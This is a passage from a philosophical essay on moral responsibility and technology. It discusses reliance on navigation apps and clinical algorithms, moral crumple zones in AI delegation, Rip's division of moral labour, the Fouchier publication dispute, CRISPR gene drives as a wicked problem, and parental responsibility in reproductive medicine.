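Some philosophers and lawyers instead trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he could control whether he drank before driving. Ben likewise chose to rely on the app. But the comparison depends on how well he could foresee trouble. Everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous, while users have little reason to expect trouble from an app that has been right for years. Sometimes they do get a warning. Kühler cites a 2018 news report about a police sign on the German A73 motorway that told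 drivers not to follow their navigation systems. A driver who ignored such a sign would have a much weaker excuse.

One could also give up the control principle itself. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand start from what they call a "paradox of control" in modern technological society, and their title suggests that responsibility can extend beyond control. This is easier to accept for prospective responsibility than for blame. Ben can take on the task of helping the cyclist whether or not he controlled the accident, but blaming him for what he could not control seems unfair. Kühler understands the control principle as a principle of fairness. On his reading, it makes sense to hold people responsible for what they did not control, but doing so is unfair unless something else justifies it.

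The most convincing approach is probably to blame Anna and Ben equally for relying carelessly on the app, and to settle the cyclist's compensation separately. This reduces the influence of luck on blame but doesn't remove it, since it was also luck that the app led them, rather than other equally careless drivers, to a closed lane.

### Decisions that an algorithm prepares

More is at stake when the person following the advice is deciding about someone else. Kühler mentions a judge who uses a predictive algorithm to decide whether a child should go into foster care. If she cannot assess the algorithm's suggestion in terms of good or bad reasons, she can only trust that it works about as well as careful human judgement. For a detailed discussion, he refers readers to Di Nucci and Grote's chapter in the volume, on algorithmic decision-making and the problem of control.

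In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) develops his own view of control, starting from the observation that people often introduce new technology to gain control over a task and then fear that the machines are taking control away from them. The book has chapters on direct control and on delegation. The Living Library's summary includes a political parallel, in which citizens delegate power to representatives to improve democratic government and then feel powerless because they have no direct control.

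Delegation may help explain the paradox. People who delegate a task may lose control over the steps but gain control over the result, as a passenger does when taking a taxi through a strange city. Di Nucci wrote the book alone, so it does not settle which kind of control he and Grote think the judge loses or keeps. But the distinction helps with her case. Like the judge in Coeckelbergh's example, she owes the people affected a reason for her decision, and better results on average would not give them one.

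A medical example helps separate the two kinds of control. *Artificial intelligence in health care* discusses AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment based on the outcomes of thousands of earlier patients. It produces a new recommendation every four hours, whereas busy doctors sometimes leave a treatment unchanged even when the patient's condition has changed. It may also recommend sudden changes in drug dose, against usual practice. The doctor makes the final decision but lets the system interpret the data, which weakens both the control and the knowledge that responsibility requires. The patient might do better even as the doctor becomes less able to explain the treatment.

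Ferreira describes the related worry that people's agency is under threat when they use algorithms they cannot understand. A doctor who does not understand the whole calculation can still reduce the problem, for instance by knowing how well the system has done with similar patients and when it tends to fail. She would then have reasons to trust the system, even if she did not know the reasons for a particular dose. That may be enough for her to rely on it responsibly, as she can with a laboratory test she could not carry out herself.

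The person who makes the final decision is also a convenient person to blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses this danger in long chains of AI agents that pass tasks to one another. It uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which human experts have no meaningful control over the outcome and are there merely to absorb liability. This differs from Kühler's moral luck, despite the resemblance, because moral luck requires that people are rightly held responsible. An expert who could not have changed the outcome has a good claim that the blame is misplaced.

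The paper's suggested remedy is "cognitive friction", which means making oversight effortful enough that people have to think. Too many requests for approval would have the opposite effect, because overseers might begin to grant them by habit. A hospital that wanted its doctors to answer for their decisions would therefore have to ask for their approval rarely and give them enough time and information to refuse.

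## Who is responsible when many people share in a technology's effects?

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, uses the term "division of moral labour" for the way scientists, firms, regulators and the public share out moral tasks. For example, when a hospital decides what its doctors must check before they follow a computer's advice, it gives them one moral task and leaves others to the software company and the regulator. The title of Rip's chapter, *Technology and Evolving and Contested Division of Moral Labour* (2020), reflects that these divisions change and that people argue over them.

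### Words for moral tasks

Rip treats responsibility as part of a still-evolving "responsibility language" that dates from the late eighteenth century. People use it to discuss who should carry which moral tasks, both while the division of tasks is taking shape and once it begins to settle. Bayertz and Beck date the noun's wide use later, but a word can exist for decades before most people use it. According to BBVA OpenMind, older ethical theories of virtue, rights or duty hardly appealed to responsibility. Rip adds that "scientist" was a new word at about the same time; once an occupation has a name, outsiders can ask what its members owe them.

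Gil wants to drop the word "responsibility" because it is vague. Rip's history suggests a reason to keep it, since people need some way to talk about tasks that no law or job description has assigned yet. But his own examples show that such talk can commit a company to little. The hotel company Accor greets guests who check in online with a slogan about "responsible tourism that respects children" and urges them not to look away. In the slogan as Rip quotes it, Accor gives guests part of a task without stating what the hotel will do. The tyre maker Michelin announced a zero-deforestation policy along with a goal of producing rubber responsibly, so outsiders can at least check whether its suppliers are still clearing forest.

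Product labels can move tasks in the same way. Rip and Harald Throne-Holst have written about labels for consumer goods that contain nanomaterials. European law, for example, requires the word "nano" in the ingredients list of a sun cream that contains them. The label lets buyers avoid these materials, but it also lets the manufacturer say that buyers knew about them, though few buyers can judge the risk. The label is therefore fair to buyers only if someone competent has also checked the product.

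### Who decides about dangerous knowledge?

Rip's main example is the handling of dangerous knowledge, meaning findings that someone could use to do serious harm. He cites the preface to a 1537 book on ballistics by the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia. Tartaglia recalls two decisions he made himself. He destroyed his papers after coming to think it shameful to improve gunnery, then changed his mind when a Turkish attack threatened.

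The virologist Ron Fouchier was in a very different position when he and his team in Rotterdam wanted to publish their research on an engineered bird flu virus. According to Rip, a US biosecurity board did not allow publication. Fouchier got permission after two high-level expert meetings on the security risks, especially the risk of human infection, and the paper came out in the summer of 2012.

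Formally, the board could only advise. In late 2011 it had recommended that the journal leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because health agencies could use the findings to monitor viruses in the wild. The board then reviewed a revised manuscript and changed its advice. Meanwhile, the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the paper abroad, and he applied for one under protest.

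Security and public health were both good grounds, but it's hard to say who would have had to answer if someone had later misused the paper. Fouchier could have pointed to the permission he received, the board to its advisory role, and the Dutch government to the experts. The question also came up only after the team had finished the experiments and written the paper. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review certain kinds of risky biological research that they funded or were considering funding. This gave funders a task that had until then fallen largely to researchers and journals, and it's a good example of a division of moral labour beginning to settle.

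### When consultation becomes an excuse

Much of Rip's work concerns responsible research and innovation, a European policy programme for involving society in research while its direction can still change. He attributes the programme's popularity partly to European funding and academic fashion, but expects some related activities, such as those at funding agencies, to outlast the fashion.

He warns of the "temptation of tractability", which leads people to reduce a problem to the parts they can easily handle. They consult the public early, perhaps to make sure it will accept the product, although the real difficulties may come after release. They also concentrate on risks, which seem easier to deal with than social and ethical questions.

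Early consultation can become an excuse. Rip imagines someone telling a technology's developer that, since there was interaction with society beforehand, "you cannot be blamed for what happens afterwards". Suppose a company holds three citizens' panels about a gene-edited crop, and they discuss allergies. Ten years later, small farmers depend on the company for seed. The company consulted people, but the panel members never agreed to this dependence and had no power to prevent it.

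Consultation should still count in a company's favour if people later accuse it of negligence, because a company that changed its product after hearing objections took more care than one that asked nobody. But the company remains responsible for watching what its product does. Rip also refers to John Dewey's idea of "joint inquiry", which Dewey connected with a democracy organised around issues. Joint inquiry presumably requires that people can reopen the question when something unexpected happens, which a panel that meets once before the launch cannot do.

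### Gene editing as a wicked problem

Rip examines how people divide moral tasks, whereas Joschka Haltaufderheide starts from the individual and asks when that approach stops working. His chapter, *CRISPR-Cas and the Wicked Problem of Moral Responsibility* (2020), deals with a genome-editing method that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence system. A short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. With earlier tools, researchers had to engineer a new protein for each target, but with CRISPR-Cas they mainly have to change the guide RNA.

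Many commentators have called CRISPR-Cas a game changer, and Haltaufderheide asks what has changed for ethics. He thinks the decisive difference is that it is accessible, efficient and effective, so it attracts many new groups of users. Several of the works he cites are about do-it-yourself biology, which people practise in garages and community laboratories. The moral assessment of genome editing is also becoming more complex.

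The term "wicked problem" comes from a 1973 article by the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. A wicked problem has no agreed formulation and no clear end, unlike a "tame" problem such as one in chess, where everyone agrees what the problem is and can tell when someone has solved it. Answers to a wicked problem are better or worse, not true or false, and each attempt has effects that nobody can fully undo. Rittel and Webber nevertheless held that planners have "no right to be wrong", since they are liable for what their plans do to people.

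Haltaufderheide cites research on gene drives in mosquitoes, which fit this description well. A gene drive passes a chosen gene to nearly all offspring instead of about half, so the gene can spread through a wild population. Health officials may see a way to stop malaria, while ecologists see an intervention in a food web and a neighbouring state sees insects crossing its border without its consent. They disagree about what the problem is. A release might also be impossible to reverse.

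According to Haltaufderheide, bioethicists usually employ a model much like the classical one that Bayertz and Beck describe, in which an individual is responsible for harm if they acted intentionally and could foresee the result. Easy access to gene editing makes this model harder to apply. As more people use the technique, it may become harder to trace a harm to one person's work. Amateurs may know less than a trained geneticist about what could go wrong, so more of them could plead ignorance. Many small interventions might also add up to damage that no single user intended or could have foreseen. Jonas, whose best-known book on the subject Haltaufderheide cites, had already described in *Technology and Responsibility* (1980) a growing realm of collective action in which "doer, deed, and effect" are no longer what they were between neighbours.

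The individual model is also weaker when responsibility concerns the future. Professional scientists learn their duties during training, and employers, funders and ethics committees remind them. A hobbyist may have none of these. Even among professionals, appeals to individual conscience have limits. In a 2015 article that Haltaufderheide cites, prominent scientists and ethicists strongly discouraged heritable genome editing in patients. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos.

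He Jiankui's case also shows where the old model still works. He acted deliberately, others had warned of the risks, and in 2019 a Chinese court gave him and two colleagues prison or suspended sentences. Editing an embryo and bringing it to birth requires a clinic, however cheap the editing has become, so few people could be responsible. Haltaufderheide's argument is probably strongest for releases into the environment and widespread amateur use, and weaker for human reproduction, which has caused much of the public alarm.

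Haltaufderheide concludes that people should think of moral responsibility more broadly and develop systematic accounts of prospective responsibility that go beyond the individual. The chapter ends with an agenda for such an account, which the abstract doesn't describe, but his references suggest what he draws on. They include a handbook article on "system responsibility" and an essay on *Risikomündigkeit*, roughly the maturity to deal with risk under complex conditions.

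He also cites Nancy Roberts, who distinguished three strategies for coping with wicked problems: leaving the decision to a few authorities, competing for the power to decide, and collaborating. Collaboration on a gene drive would include villagers and neighbouring states as well as the laboratory, and would make it harder to say afterwards whose decision it was.

### Does anyone still have to answer?

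An account that gives everyone some responsibility could leave nobody accountable. In the later collection *Rethinking Responsibility*, Gräb-Schmidt, Menga and Schlenker start from the worry that complex structures spread responsibility so thinly that people can no longer perceive it. The same difficulty arises with computer systems. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, explains that it is hard to show that any one party is responsible or that each deserves some percentage of the blame.

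Percentages suit compensation better than blame. If a court awards a victim €100,000, whatever one defendant pays reduces what the others owe. Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed sum. If two inspectors each ignore the same crack in a dam, each may be as much to blame as if the other had never been there. So adding more responsible people does not automatically make each of them less responsible. Each person's responsibility decreases mainly when each has less control or knowledge than a single person would have had, or when nobody knows whose job it was.

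The last of these problems has a practical remedy, because prospective responsibility can create the retrospective kind. Gorgoni sorts the legal meanings of responsibility by whether they are passive or active and by how they relate to time. Roughly, a person can be held responsible or can take responsibility, and others can later hold a person to a task they have taken on. Suppose a law requires companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check who their customers are. A company that skips the check has failed in its own task, even if it never intended or foresaw what the customer did. Holding it responsible for that failure also satisfies the control principle that Kühler discusses, since the company controlled whether it made the check.

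Such a remedy needs more than good intentions. Rip cites a study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) of Responsible Care, a programme in which American chemical companies pledged to improve their environmental and safety performance. The programme had no explicit sanctions at the time, so a company that did little to keep the industry's shared pledge had little to fear. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly than other companies.

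Haltaufderheide's wider notion of responsibility can therefore leave people accountable, provided that each task is assigned to someone able to carry it out and an authority checks their work. Some harm will still fall outside the assigned tasks, especially with a wicked problem, where nobody can list all the tasks in advance, and there may be nobody to blame for it. Legislators can still decide in advance who pays for such harm, and they can have a public body look for gaps in the assigned tasks. That body would be answerable for how well it looked, though hardly for every harm it missed.

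### Parents, donors and doctors

Reproductive medicine also involves many people. Doctors take part in the conception, and a third person may donate sperm or eggs or carry the pregnancy. In *Reproductive Medicine and Parental Responsibility* (2020), the volume's last chapter, Tatjana Noemi Tömmel argues that this does not change what parents owe their children. The techniques create new situations, but existing ethical principles cover them. In her view, parenthood itself, rather than the techniques, needs special attention from philosophers, and it demands the virtues of respect, love and responsivity.

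Tömmel's sources on responsivity include Mary Ainsworth's research on how mothers and infants respond to each other's signals, so she probably means attention to what a particular child needs. The virtues also change as the child develops. Respect for an embryo can only be very general, because there is no reason yet to think it has individual needs. Tömmel says her account applies fully only to small children and changes gradually as they grow up.

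Donor conception is a good test of Tömmel's view. The German association Spenderkinder campaigns for the right of donor children to know their genetic parents. Tömmel cites a study by Susan Golombok and colleagues, which followed children up to the age of fourteen and found better family relationships and well-being where parents had told them early about their origins. The existing principle of honesty towards one's child seems to cover telling them early, but parents can't name a donor whom the clinic never recorded. Donors and clinics therefore need tasks of their own that parental virtue cannot replace.

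Tömmel also considers a fairness argument from the philosopher John Harris, who asks why states should restrict irresponsible people who need medical help to have a child when they leave irresponsible fertile people alone. She replies that a state could control natural reproduction only by drastic means such as forced sterilisation or abortion. This explains why the state doesn't interfere with natural reproduction, but it doesn't yet show that the state should restrict assisted reproduction. Although her chapter centres on the virtues of parents, Tömmel also discusses a public role in decisions about genetic intervention, which Jürgen Habermas would limit to "highly generalized evils". As she reads him, the public must decide which conditions these are through debate and democratic lawmaking, and no individual may decide it alone.

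### Enhancement, nature and future people

The publisher's overview of Beck and Kühler's volume lists moral enhancement, environmental ethics and big data among its debates. Coeckelbergh and Loh discuss big data when they question whether the self-sufficient individual is the right model of a responsible agent. A bookseller's keywords for the volume add future generations and responsible design. Neither list gives chapter titles, so the lists suggest likely subjects for the five chapters not yet discussed, but not what those chapters argue.

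Supporters of moral enhancement hope to make people better at carrying out moral tasks, whereas Rip and Haltaufderheide are concerned with how people divide such tasks or take them on together. Someone would still have to decide what counts as better and answer for the side effects. Gorgoni therefore treats human enhancement as a matter of governance and asks what responsible research and innovation could contribute.

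Environmental damage raises the problem of shared effects on the largest scale. Jonas calls the vulnerability of nature the first major change in the inherited picture of ethics, and observes that people did not suspect it until the damage began to show. He also holds that all earlier ethics treated the human condition as fixed. Many of the people environmental damage will affect are not yet alive and cannot hold anyone to account, so people living now would have to create an authority to do it for them.
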